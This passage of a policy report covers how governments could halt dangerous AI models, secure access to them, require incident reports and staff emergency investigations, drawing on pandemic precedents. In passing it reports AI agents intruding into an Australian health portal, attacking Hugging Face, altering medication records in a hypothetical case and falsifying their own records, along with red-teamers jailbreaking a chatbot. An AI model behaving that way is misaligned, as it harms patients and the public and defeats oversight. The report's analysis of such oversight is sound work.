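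An order also needs a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. Under the US bill, defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. But a developer earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would still take in more each day it defied the order than it paid in fines. The department also has to give notice and offer a hearing before it can fine anyone. In the European Union, the limit is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, the same as thirty days of fines at the American maximum.

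The US bill also lets Homeland Security ask the Attorney General to seek a court order. This power may matter more in practice than the fines, because executives who defy a court risk prison.

### Who should receive the order?

The US bill puts the duty on the company that runs the model. That works when the company is cooperative, American and in control of every copy. It does little about open-weight models, though the department would have to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions. SB 1047 had the same limit. A California Assembly analysis reassured programmers that models they downloaded would contain no kill switch.

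Sobel's amendment targets data centres instead. Operators in Britain would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI backs the amendment, argues that Britain isn't sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on its own soil. A British minister could use this power against an open-weight model, or against a foreign developer that ignored an order to stop, but only if the model was running on computers in Britain.

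Shutting down a whole data centre could do more damage than the dangerous model itself. The building may also host a bank, a university and a hospital's records, and its operator may not know which machines are running what. An order would be more precise if the operator could cut off a single customer, and California's advisers propose that developers work out their containment plans with their cloud providers. They concede that models already running on independent outside servers would still be hard to stop. A well-designed law would probably direct the order to the developer first and let officials turn to the cloud company if the developer refused or couldn't comply.

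### The case against a halt power

The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

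Reasonable arguments support this approach. Companies stopped their own agents in July and later paused some of their own training, without any official telling them to. They may also talk more openly to officials who can't punish them, and the two sides can revise a voluntary agreement in weeks as the technology changes. Critics of stricter rules also argue that slowing American developers would make the country less competitive.

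The competitiveness argument is stronger against other proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, which would slow American companies. A halt power burdens a developer very little until there is an emergency. The developer has to maintain a way to shut its model down, which it presumably wants anyway, and to report incidents.

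The voluntary approach also fails when a company disagrees with the government about the danger and declines to stop, which is the situation a halt power is meant for. Newsom compared the voluntary approach to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". That is unfair to companies that did stop, but the accord covers only the six companies that signed it, and only for as long as they choose to follow it.

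The administration's own conduct is harder to reconcile with its argument. In June it gave Anthropic a binding order under export law, even though it had no power designed for the purpose. Just Security cited the order as further evidence that the parties needed a more stable system of regulation. Lawmakers seem to be choosing between creating a halt power with a defined trigger and a right of appeal, and leaving alarmed officials to use whatever older statutes they can find.

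But a new power won't replace the improvised ones unless the law makes it the only way to halt a deployment, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. Another jailbreak wouldn't count as a covered incident under the Act, so officials worried about one could use export controls again. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the trigger broad enough to include the cases that will alarm officials, or forbid them to use other laws for this.

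Some campaigners make the opposite objection, that standby powers come too late. California's advisers recommended that the state hold a power to cap the use of AI to develop better AI, but not use the power yet. AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls for the cap at once because "by the time the danger is clear it may be too late". A halt power could also come too late if a model did its damage in minutes. Allowing mild measures on weak evidence would help somewhat, as would automatic cut-offs run by the developer. Neither will satisfy people who think the model shouldn't exist, and a power to halt deployments isn't designed to settle that argument.

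A state power raises a further difficulty, because many of the largest developers are in California and a state order there could switch off a model worldwide. Congress might prevent this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's list of the subjects the bill covers doesn't include shutdown orders, so courts might have to decide whether California's power survived. Until they did, a developer could receive an order from California to switch off a model and a request from Washington to keep it running to defend federal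 networks, with no rule for choosing between them.

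## How can access to models be agreed before a crisis?

Officials who can halt a model still have to find out whether it is dangerous, which usually requires the developer's records and a working version of the model. Governments have a similar problem with vaccines, which private companies make and every country wants at once when a pandemic begins. In 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework to settle part of that problem in advance. Under it, manufacturers promise a share of their future vaccines in exchange for samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

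### The influenza contracts

A company that receives a sample from the WHO's laboratory network has to sign a binding contract, as WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains. Under WHO's 2011 model text, makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. They can, for example, donate a tenth of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserve a tenth at an affordable price, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Negotiators can set the vaccine share between 5 and 20 per cent. Disputes that the parties can't settle go to binding arbitration.

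By 2026 the WHO had signed 17 of these contracts with vaccine makers that together would produce an estimated 87 per cent of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026) calculate in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* that the WHO would receive about 11 per cent of world output, or 940 million doses in the first year if all went well. The companies promised percentages of their output, so the WHO's supply would grow with production and nobody had to guess the size of the pandemic beforehand. The parties review each contract at least every four years to check that it would still work in an emergency.

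It is uncertain whether the contracts would work, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* cites a 2019 article in the Milbank Quarterly, which concluded that the framework would probably secure the virus samples but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, who all work for the WHO, are more hopeful. But they concede that the contracts are subject to national export rules, so a government could restrict exports of vaccines made on its territory, as some rich countries did during COVID-19.

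Nobody could test the contracts in 2020, because WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. No comparable agreements existed for a coronavirus. Within twelve months of the first vaccines, rich countries had fully vaccinated 70 per cent of their people, while low-income countries had fully vaccinated 4 per cent. A tenth of vaccine production, delivered from the first weeks, might have narrowed that gap.

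Some of the framework's other work did apply beyond influenza. Manufacturers have paid more than $350 million into it, and the WHO has used part of the money to train medicine regulators and help countries write vaccination plans. According to Rawlings and colleagues, 47 of the 48 countries whose regulators received this help went on to license at least one COVID-19 vaccine. They give no figure for countries without the help, so it is unclear how much it contributed. Still, unlike the supply contracts, which covered only influenza, the training can help regulators assess a vaccine against any virus.

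### Extending the bargain to other diseases

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to fix the problem of scope.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement's Article 12, as reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), covers pathogens with pandemic potential in general. Participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, donating at least half of that share and reserving the rest at affordable prices.

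Member states left the definitions and terms to an annex, which they still haven't finished. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to a WHO statement republished by Africa Global Village (*WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). In September most developing countries asked for standard contracts with manufacturers, while the EU opposed what its chief negotiator called a "transactional approach" (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, argued that countries shouldn't have to rely on improvised negotiations during a pandemic.

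The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), member states now aim to finish by May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds before then.

An access agreement for AI could fail the way the influenza contracts did. If it covers only models a developer is about to release, it leaves out internal models like the one that did most of the attacking in July. If it covers only tests for biological weapons and hacking, officials may have no right to records when an agent starts changing prescriptions. A safer agreement would cover every advanced model the developer runs, including modified copies, and any serious incident, whatever its cause.

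But broad agreements are harder to reach. The influenza framework has produced usable contracts for one disease, while its more general successor has produced none after a year and a half. A safety institute that waits for a perfect agreement may have none when a crisis begins. It could first sign a narrow agreement that automatically covers the developer's new models and sets a date for adding other kinds of incident.

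### What AI institutes have now

The UK AI Security Institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its researchers don't learn how developers train their models, according to a New York Times profile in The Indian Express. But when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

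Developers benefit from taking part because the institute's testers look for ways past a model's safeguards and tell the company what they find, so it can fix the faults before criminals discover them. A developer that stops sending models to the institute loses some free expert testing, but this gives the institute less leverage than the WHO has over vaccine makers, who can't get its virus samples without signing an agreement.

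In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor in the United States signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 added to these agreements.

These arrangements mainly cover testing a model before its release. In an emergency, officials would need to know what a released model had done for a particular customer, and the right to test a model before release doesn't by itself let them read that customer's logs.

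Embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer, could help investigations start sooner. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for them in September 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to the practice. In July, outside investigators started work nine days after OpenAI had identified its agents. Evaluators already there, with working accounts and some knowledge of the company's systems, could have started the same day. They might also have asked in late May why agents were using a message board.

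But an evaluator may be reluctant to ask awkward questions if the company can end its access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. Governor Newsom's advisers suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, CalMatters reported. And if an evaluator's contract requires it to keep everything confidential, the government may learn of an emergency no sooner than it would have without an evaluator.

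### British access in doubt

By September 2026 the British institute had lost some of the access it had in April. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

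On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

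A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, though the British government played down its importance. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

The American reason is plausible. If a model can find flaws in government networks, it makes sense to repair them before more people get access to the model. The request was also for a delay rather than a ban, so the effect on Britain depends on how long the American review takes. A week's delay would hardly matter for a routine test, but it could use up most of the time available in an emergency.

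In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with the US government. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore didn't show that the institute had regained all the access it wanted, though ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. According to The Indian Express, Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the testing would continue.

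The dispute showed that a supplier's own government can stop delivery, a weakness Rawlings and colleagues also found in the influenza contracts. The British institute's agreements are with companies, and a company is unlikely to defy the White House to keep a voluntary promise to a foreign agency. A formal American order would probably have overridden even a binding contract. The export order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, so it presumably applied to British testers.

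### Terms to settle in advance

An agreement meant for emergencies has to settle more than one for routine testing, which can rely heavily on goodwill because the two sides can discuss anything unclear the following week.

| Term | What the parties should settle | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Named people and deputies on both sides, reachable at all hours | A call on Friday evening reaches a general help desk |
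| Level of access | Who may use the interface, logs, weights or a version without safeguards, and how soon | Lawyers negotiate while the model keeps running |
| Security clearance | Vetted testers, and vetted company staff who may see intelligence | Officials can't tell the developer why they are worried |
| Secure facilities | Where testers work and where they keep sensitive material | Testers have a right to examine the model but nowhere safe to do it |
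| Evidence | Which records the developer must preserve, and from what moment | Routine deletion removes the logs |
| Confidentiality | What officials may tell victims, other agencies and the public | The institute knows which customers are at risk but can't warn them |
| Allies | Which governments receive results or access, and after how long | An ally under attack waits for another country's review |
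| Refusal | A deadline, a senior person to decide, and a consequence | Officials go on asking |

The level of access is probably the hardest term to agree. Testers who can use only the interface, as customers do, can check whether a reported jailbreak works. Testers who have a version without safeguards can find out what a criminal could do after bypassing them. They would need the logs to find out whether the agent had altered the hospital group's medication records. With the weights, they could run and modify the model on their own computers, which might be necessary if they no longer trusted the developer's systems.

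The weights are also the most dangerous thing to hand over, because a thief who copied them could run the model indefinitely. In an agreement, the developer could therefore promise to provide an affected customer's logs within an hour and a version of the model without safeguards within a day, but allow work on the weights only in a secure room on its premises. The hospital's logs would contain patients' details, so the hospital group and the developer could settle in their own contract which records officials may see in an emergency.

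The parties should also test the agreement. The WHO's four-year reviews would be much too infrequent for AI, because a developer may replace its main model several times a year and a named contact may leave within months. An institute could call the emergency number every month, at an inconvenient time, and ask for a harmless set of logs.

### How soon must a developer report?

An access agreement is of little use if officials don't know that an incident has happened. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Newsom's advisers want to cut the 15 days to 48 hours. New York's law allows 72 hours.

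News of such incidents can take months to reach governments and the public. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government portal that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to files there. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Officials made it public on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

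So at least 72 days passed between the intrusion and the warning. Unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves, Australian officials couldn't use that time to find out which files the agent had opened, close the hole it had used, or check other portals for the same hole. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about the July attack on the day it made the connection.

OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government about the incident, depending on which day in August it found out. A 48-hour rule would have cut that delay by at least eight days. But at least a month had already passed before OpenAI knew, and no reporting deadline can shorten that period, because the deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident. Better monitoring or an embedded evaluator might have shortened it.

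The Californian deadline probably wouldn't have applied. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and reading files on a portal is none of these. Even if the deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to California, not Australia. Newsom's advisers also want companies to report a wider range of incidents, which may matter more than the shorter deadline. Requiring companies to tell the victim at the same time as the state would also help.

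Very short deadlines have drawbacks. After 48 hours a developer may not know what happened, and its engineers may have to choose between writing the report and stopping the agent. If the penalties are high, its lawyers may also report every oddity, and officials could miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. Requiring two reports would reduce these problems. The developer would send a few lines within 48 hours, saying what it had seen and who might be affected, and a full account after 15 days.

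Somebody also has to be available to read the report and act on it when it arrives, even at night. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, objects that "reporting is not response". It points out that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

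### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect. The British institute got access to Mythos in April without any power to demand it, and it can ask for things that no legislator has thought of. A developer compelled by law might hand over only what the statute lists, and only after its lawyers had reviewed it.

The argument for compulsory access is that the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. Voluntary access can also end without anyone breaking a rule, as Britain found in September. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, said that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". California has passed laws to register outside evaluators and set standards for them, but companies don't have to use those evaluators.

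Some invented figures show why a government might want both. Suppose nine developers in ten answer a voluntary request for logs within four hours. The tenth refuses, and officials then need ten days to get the logs another way. The average wait is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 240 = 27.6 hours

Now suppose that officials use a legal demand every time, and that it takes 24 hours because lawyers on both sides examine it. The average is 24 hours, slightly better overall but much worse for the nine cooperative companies. If officials instead ask first and make the legal demand only after four hours without an answer, the average falls to

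0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (4 + 24) = 6.4 hours

This assumes that companies stay as helpful as before when they know that officials have a legal power in reserve. If every developer called its lawyers at the first request, most of the advantage would disappear. Keeping the testers separate from the people who punish could limit this risk. The safety institute would ask for voluntary access, and a regulator would demand it only if the company refused. The EU's AI Office could already make such a demand under its power to evaluate models.

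Compulsory access wouldn't have solved Britain's problem in September, however. If Parliament had made it an offence to withhold a model from the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and a request from the White House, and they might have kept their newest models out of Britain. An agreement between the two governments, with a time limit on the American review and an exception for emergencies, would probably achieve more. Britain has something to offer in return, since its institute is larger and better funded than the American one. But Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and his administration may not want to promise any ally a deadline.

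## Who would do the technical work in a surge?

An access agreement can give officials a working model and its logs, but someone still has to interpret them. In March 2020, Britain needed extra people to test drugs against COVID-19 and to care for patients. It assigned the drug testing to research staff already working in hospitals, who enrolled a patient within nine days. For patient care, it appealed to retired clinicians, among others, and most of the volunteers were still waiting for work when the first wave peaked.

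### Nine days to the first patient

In early 2020 doctors were treating COVID-19 with drugs that nobody had properly tested against it. They disagreed particularly about steroids, which many guidelines advised against but half the patients in some groups received.

The RECOVERY trial, led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford, randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care or one of several existing drugs. Emma Wilkinson's *RECOVERY trial* reports that Landray's team knew trials of Ebola treatments had taken so long to set up that the outbreak had passed. They wrote the protocol on a Tuesday and submitted it for ethical approval that Friday. The first patient joined on 19 March, and 172 sites had enrolled 7,586 patients by 24 April.

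The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced the first important result on 16 June. According to The BMJ's *Covid-19*, that was 98 days after Horby and Landray drafted the protocol. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), reports the final figures: 22.9 per cent of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 per cent, or roughly one death fewer for every eight patients treated. Patients on oxygen alone benefited less, and those who needed no oxygen didn't benefit and may have done slightly worse, though that could be chance.

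A small trial could easily have missed the overall effect. The steering committee calculated that it needed at least 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths. Great Western Hospitals in Wiltshire enrolled 57 patients in its first 20 days. At that rate it would have taken nearly six years to enrol 6,000 by itself.

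Two clinical trials units at Oxford, one of which normally studied pregnancy and newborn babies, dropped their other work to run the RECOVERY trial. Three software developers built the main IT systems in 72 hours, a job that usually takes months, according to Oxford Population Health. In the hospitals, the trial relied on doctors and research nurses, supported by a national clinical research network. Landray's slides, *RECOVERY trial*, explained that these staff needed no extra training in research practice because the tasks resembled their normal work. Enrolling a patient took about five minutes after consent. The organisers kept the work light because front-line hospitals had little capacity for research, and they took the idea from a heart attack trial of the 1980s, according to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*.

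Quick approval and official support contributed to the speed, as well as the staff. The medicines regulator cut its approval time for COVID-19 trials from 60–90 days to 6–10, The BMJ reported, and the country's chief medical officers wrote to every hospital trust urging it to take part. Without the quick approval, Britain's research nurses might have spent the spring waiting for permission, like the American laboratories that were able to test for the virus but weren't yet allowed to.

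### The volunteers who waited

On 17 March 2020 NHS leaders asked hospitals to approach clinicians who had given up their licence in the previous three years, according to the National Audit Office's *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19* (2020). Four weeks later nearly 5,000 former staff were back at work in England. Another 10,300 had completed their pre-employment checks and were due to start, according to MDDUS's *Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020). The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital had peaked the week before.

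Other counts are lower. Healthcare Digital's *Over 2,000 staff have returned to NHS to fight COVID-19* says that 25,000 people signed up but only 1,600 were working in hospitals by April. Depending on which count is right, between one in sixteen and one in five volunteers was at work that month. *Covid-19 Didn’t Bring Retired Nurses Back* (2021) reports that 1,007 of 71,000 former nurses returned during the first peak. The 71,000 were all those eligible, including people who never volunteered, so the result looks worse than it was.

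An NHS report quoted in The Independent's *Bid to boost nurse staffing in hospitals ahead of coronavirus failed* blamed slow, centrally managed employment checks. Officials also contacted the nurses infrequently and didn't explain the delays, so some may have given up. The National Audit Office found that hospitals had enough beds and breathing equipment for their COVID-19 patients that spring, so some hospitals may also not have needed the returners.

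A Dutch appeal drew a similar response. About 20,000 retired or absent health workers offered to return, and more than 3,000 were working by the end of March, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic presents an opportunity to develop more sustainable health workforces*.

Some returners would also have been out of practice. *Just when I thought I was out, they pull me back in* cautions against assuming that a doctor who retired many years ago can still work safely. One alternative was to keep track of people who had recently done the job. Professor Simon Ball told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) about hospital staff who had trained to support intensive care and became known as the "reservist workforce". When intensive care needed help again, managers knew who had the training and experience.

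### What the AI institutes could do now

The UK AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in 2026 and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to the New York Times profile in The Indian Express. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British total probably covers several years, but even spread over ten, it would be nearly five times the American budget each year. The American centre has since lost staff.

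The British team best showed what it can do when it published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute already had access, testers and a building. Around the same time, it was measuring how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. Its red team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

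Six days is the time from announcement to publication, so the work took longer if testing began before the announcement. It was also easier than emergency work would be, because the testers could plan how to find out what a model could do. After an incident, they would have to work out what a model had done from records that might be incomplete or false. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had time for only a limited set of questions.

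An institute of a hundred people would struggle to staff a full investigation. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. An emergency that needed twelve specialists on duty at all times would occupy about 50 people, half the institute, and routine testing of new models would largely stop. People can work longer hours for a while, as the RECOVERY team did, but one of that team's leaders said they couldn't have kept it up.

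### Designing a technical reserve

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* says the government's plans for a health emergency should state how many staff of each type it would need and how it would recruit and train them. An AI institute could start with the same kind of list. In the case of the hospital group whose agent alters medication records, the list might look like this.

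| Skill | Work in the hospital case | Where reservists might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Reproduce the unwanted changes and test whether a restriction stops them | Universities, independent evaluators, other developers |
| Cyber forensics | Copy the logs safely and find out whether an outsider steered the agent | Security firms, police, intelligence agencies |
| Infrastructure | Find every running copy of the model and confirm that it has stopped | Cloud companies, large software firms |
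| Medicine or biology | Judge which altered prescriptions are dangerous | Hospitals, research laboratories |

The last row would matter for another reason in an emergency where a model had given someone instructions for making a pathogen, because only a biologist could say whether the instructions would work.

The delays to the British returners suggest doing the paperwork before a crisis. A reservist should have a security clearance, a signed contract, a laptop and an account on the institute's systems. The contract would set how quickly the person must report, how long they would serve, and who is liable for mistakes. NHS England told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that Britain's agreements with private hospitals in 2020 came with a memorandum on sharing staff and another on clinical responsibility, because doctors from different employers were going to treat patients together.

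The roster also has to list more people than the institute needs. If the Dutch response rate applied, an institute that wanted 30 reservists would need 200 names. With checks completed in advance, the rate should be much higher, but some people will be ill or abroad, and others may be on several rosters. A security specialist whose employer is under attack by the same agent won't be free to help the government.

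To keep their skills current, reservists could spend a few days every quarter testing new models with the permanent staff. This would also show which reservists are good at the work and still responsive. AI skills probably go out of date faster than clinical ones, since the models and tools change within months.

In the RECOVERY trial, a few specialists made the work simple enough for busy hospital staff, which suggests that not everyone in a surge has to be an expert. The institute could send every customer that uses the hospital group's model a one-page procedure for saving the agent's logs, counting the changes that nobody requested, and sending back the number. By Saturday lunchtime, the institute might know whether the fault affected one customer or hundreds. This would work for a faulty program but less well for an agent that falsifies its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did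 in small experiments.

Investigators need computers as well. They may have to run a model thousands of times to reproduce a rare failure, or use an open-weight model to read logs, as Hugging Face did in July. Keeping enough advanced chips idle for this would be wasteful. NHS England reserved hospital capacity another way in 2021, through contracts that guaranteed each private hospital company a minimum monthly payment for treating NHS patients. If a local surge required it, NHS England could claim a site's full capacity, and it then reviewed every two weeks whether it still needed the site. Under a similar contract, a cloud company could rent its machines to ordinary customers until the institute called for them.

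An institute should sign such a contract before a crisis. The Treasury wanted a six-week break clause in the 2021 contracts, which delayed their signing. Local NHS bodies therefore couldn't make full use of the private hospitals in early January, when they were under heavy pressure. When NHS England asked for more capacity during the Omicron wave in December 2021, the companies would no longer give it full access. An institute should also have a second supplier, because a cloud company may have invested in the developer under investigation, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

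### Borrowing from the companies under investigation

CNAS points out that a handful of companies employ most of the people with technical expertise in advanced AI. This is the main difficulty with any reserve. The engineers who best understand a failing model are usually the ones who built it, and they have a reason to conclude that it is safe. Investigators need them, but can use them as witnesses and technicians and have someone else judge the evidence.

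Engineers from rival developers would have the necessary skills and no loyalty to the affected developer. But their employers might gain customers if the developer's model stayed switched off for two weeks, and the engineers would see a competitor's secrets. They could also be biased towards leniency if their own company's models had the same flaw.

Dividing the work would reduce these conflicts. RECOVERY's steering committee stopped assigning patients to dexamethasone without seeing how the groups compared, so its members' hopes for the drug couldn't influence the decision. In an AI investigation, an engineer from a rival company could build the test while institute staff ran it and interpreted the result. Officials could also remove the developer's name from the logs, though a specialist might still recognise the model.

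Shares are harder to deal with than salaries. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, by the time of the profile, looked as if it could soon be worth $900 billion. A permanent chair can reasonably be expected to sell, but few people would do so to join a reserve that might never be called up. A register of interests, with a rule that nobody works on a company they hold shares in, would be more realistic, though it would still exclude many of the best people from many cases.

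Pay is a bigger problem for permanent staff than for reservists. Employees of the British institute below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some called a "tour of duty". Matching a reservist's £2 million salary for a two-week emergency would cost about £77,000. The reservist's employer could offer to keep paying the salary instead, which would save the institute money but create a conflict of interest. Secondment rules would have to bar the employer from recalling the reservist early or asking what they learned, and guarantee the reservist a job to return to whatever the investigation finds.

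Competition law could also restrict cooperation between rival developers' staff. Britain needed an order to exempt some forms of cooperation between private hospitals. The order took effect on 28 March 2020, a day after ministers laid it before Parliament. Lawyers could draft an equivalent for AI companies in advance.

People outside the AI companies have fewer conflicts of interest, but academics may lack recent experience with the largest models, and former employees may still hold shares. Former employees become more independent the longer they are away from a developer, but probably also less useful.

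Contracting independent evaluators such as METR would give the government a team whose members already know one another. But there are few such organisations, and the one that knows a model best may have tested it before release, in which case it would be investigating a danger it had missed. NHS England had a similar shortage of experts without conflicts of interest in 2020, when it needed accountants to check the private hospitals' costs. It chose KPMG after informally assessing that the firm did the least auditing for the larger hospital companies. An institute could sign contracts with two or three evaluators and call whichever had worked least with the developer.

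Outside contractors can also become hard to replace. NHS Test and Trace, England's contact-tracing service, assured MPs that it would markedly reduce its use of consultants. But their number rose from 2,164 in December 2020 to 2,239 the following April, when they made up 45 per cent of its central staff, according to *NHS Test and Trace still 'heavily reliant' on consultants, NAO says* (Dunton, 2021). An AI institute that hired outsiders for every difficult case would have the same trouble, and might eventually have no one able to judge their work.

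## Do rehearsals and written procedures speed up decisions?

A safety institute can have the logs, the testers and a computer to run the model on, and still lose a weekend because nobody will decide what to do. Governments try to prevent this by writing down who decides and then practising. Britain and the United States each held a large influenza exercise in the few years before COVID-19. Officials discovered many of the weaknesses that would hamper them in 2020, but had fixed few of them by then.

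### Two exercises before the pandemic

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes the three-day British exercise held in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency forums and six prisons. In the scenario, Britain was in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. A vaccine was on order but hadn't arrived. Most participants worked from their usual desks, phoning and emailing one another to prepare for four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

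The organisers thought that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans and capacity couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of the plans. Some plans mentioned organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures existed only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Local hospitals, social care and services that deal with the dead ran short of capacity.

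The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, was a series of events in 2019 that ended with a four-day session in August. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it home. The session began 47 days after the first American case, when forecasters expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

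Participants were confused about who was in charge. The health department, HHS, was supposed to lead the federal response, but it couldn't assign tasks to other departments and had too little money to pay them for help. HHS and the disaster agency FEMA each sent briefings to the White House, so people weren't sure which ones were official. States didn't know how to ask Washington for supplies. The country also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough masks, needles and vaccine.

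By January 2020 British officials had finished a draft pandemic bill and some of the planning for extra deaths, but not the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete in June. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". This is consistent with the Inquiry's finding, because an action can be taken forward without being completed.

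The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons from the American exercise, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by HuffPost. But it had only five months between the exercise and the outbreak, which is too short to change a federal law or build a mask factory. The final report is dated January 2020, the month of the first American COVID-19 case. Britain had more than three years between Cygnus and the pandemic, so Cygnus is the better test of whether exercises lead to action.

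### Why so little changed in Britain

One reason was that often nobody was responsible for acting on the lessons. In February 2016 British officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of MERS. It produced twelve actions, including planning how to scale up testing and writing a briefing paper on South Korea's recent outbreak. The health department was supposed to assign these actions but didn't, and nobody completed the South Korea paper. In September 2020 the department conceded that understanding the Asian response sooner might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

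The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took responsibility for following up on Exercise Cygnus, but the ministerial committee above it did not meet after February 2017. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had found it reassuring that a board existed to deal with the problems.

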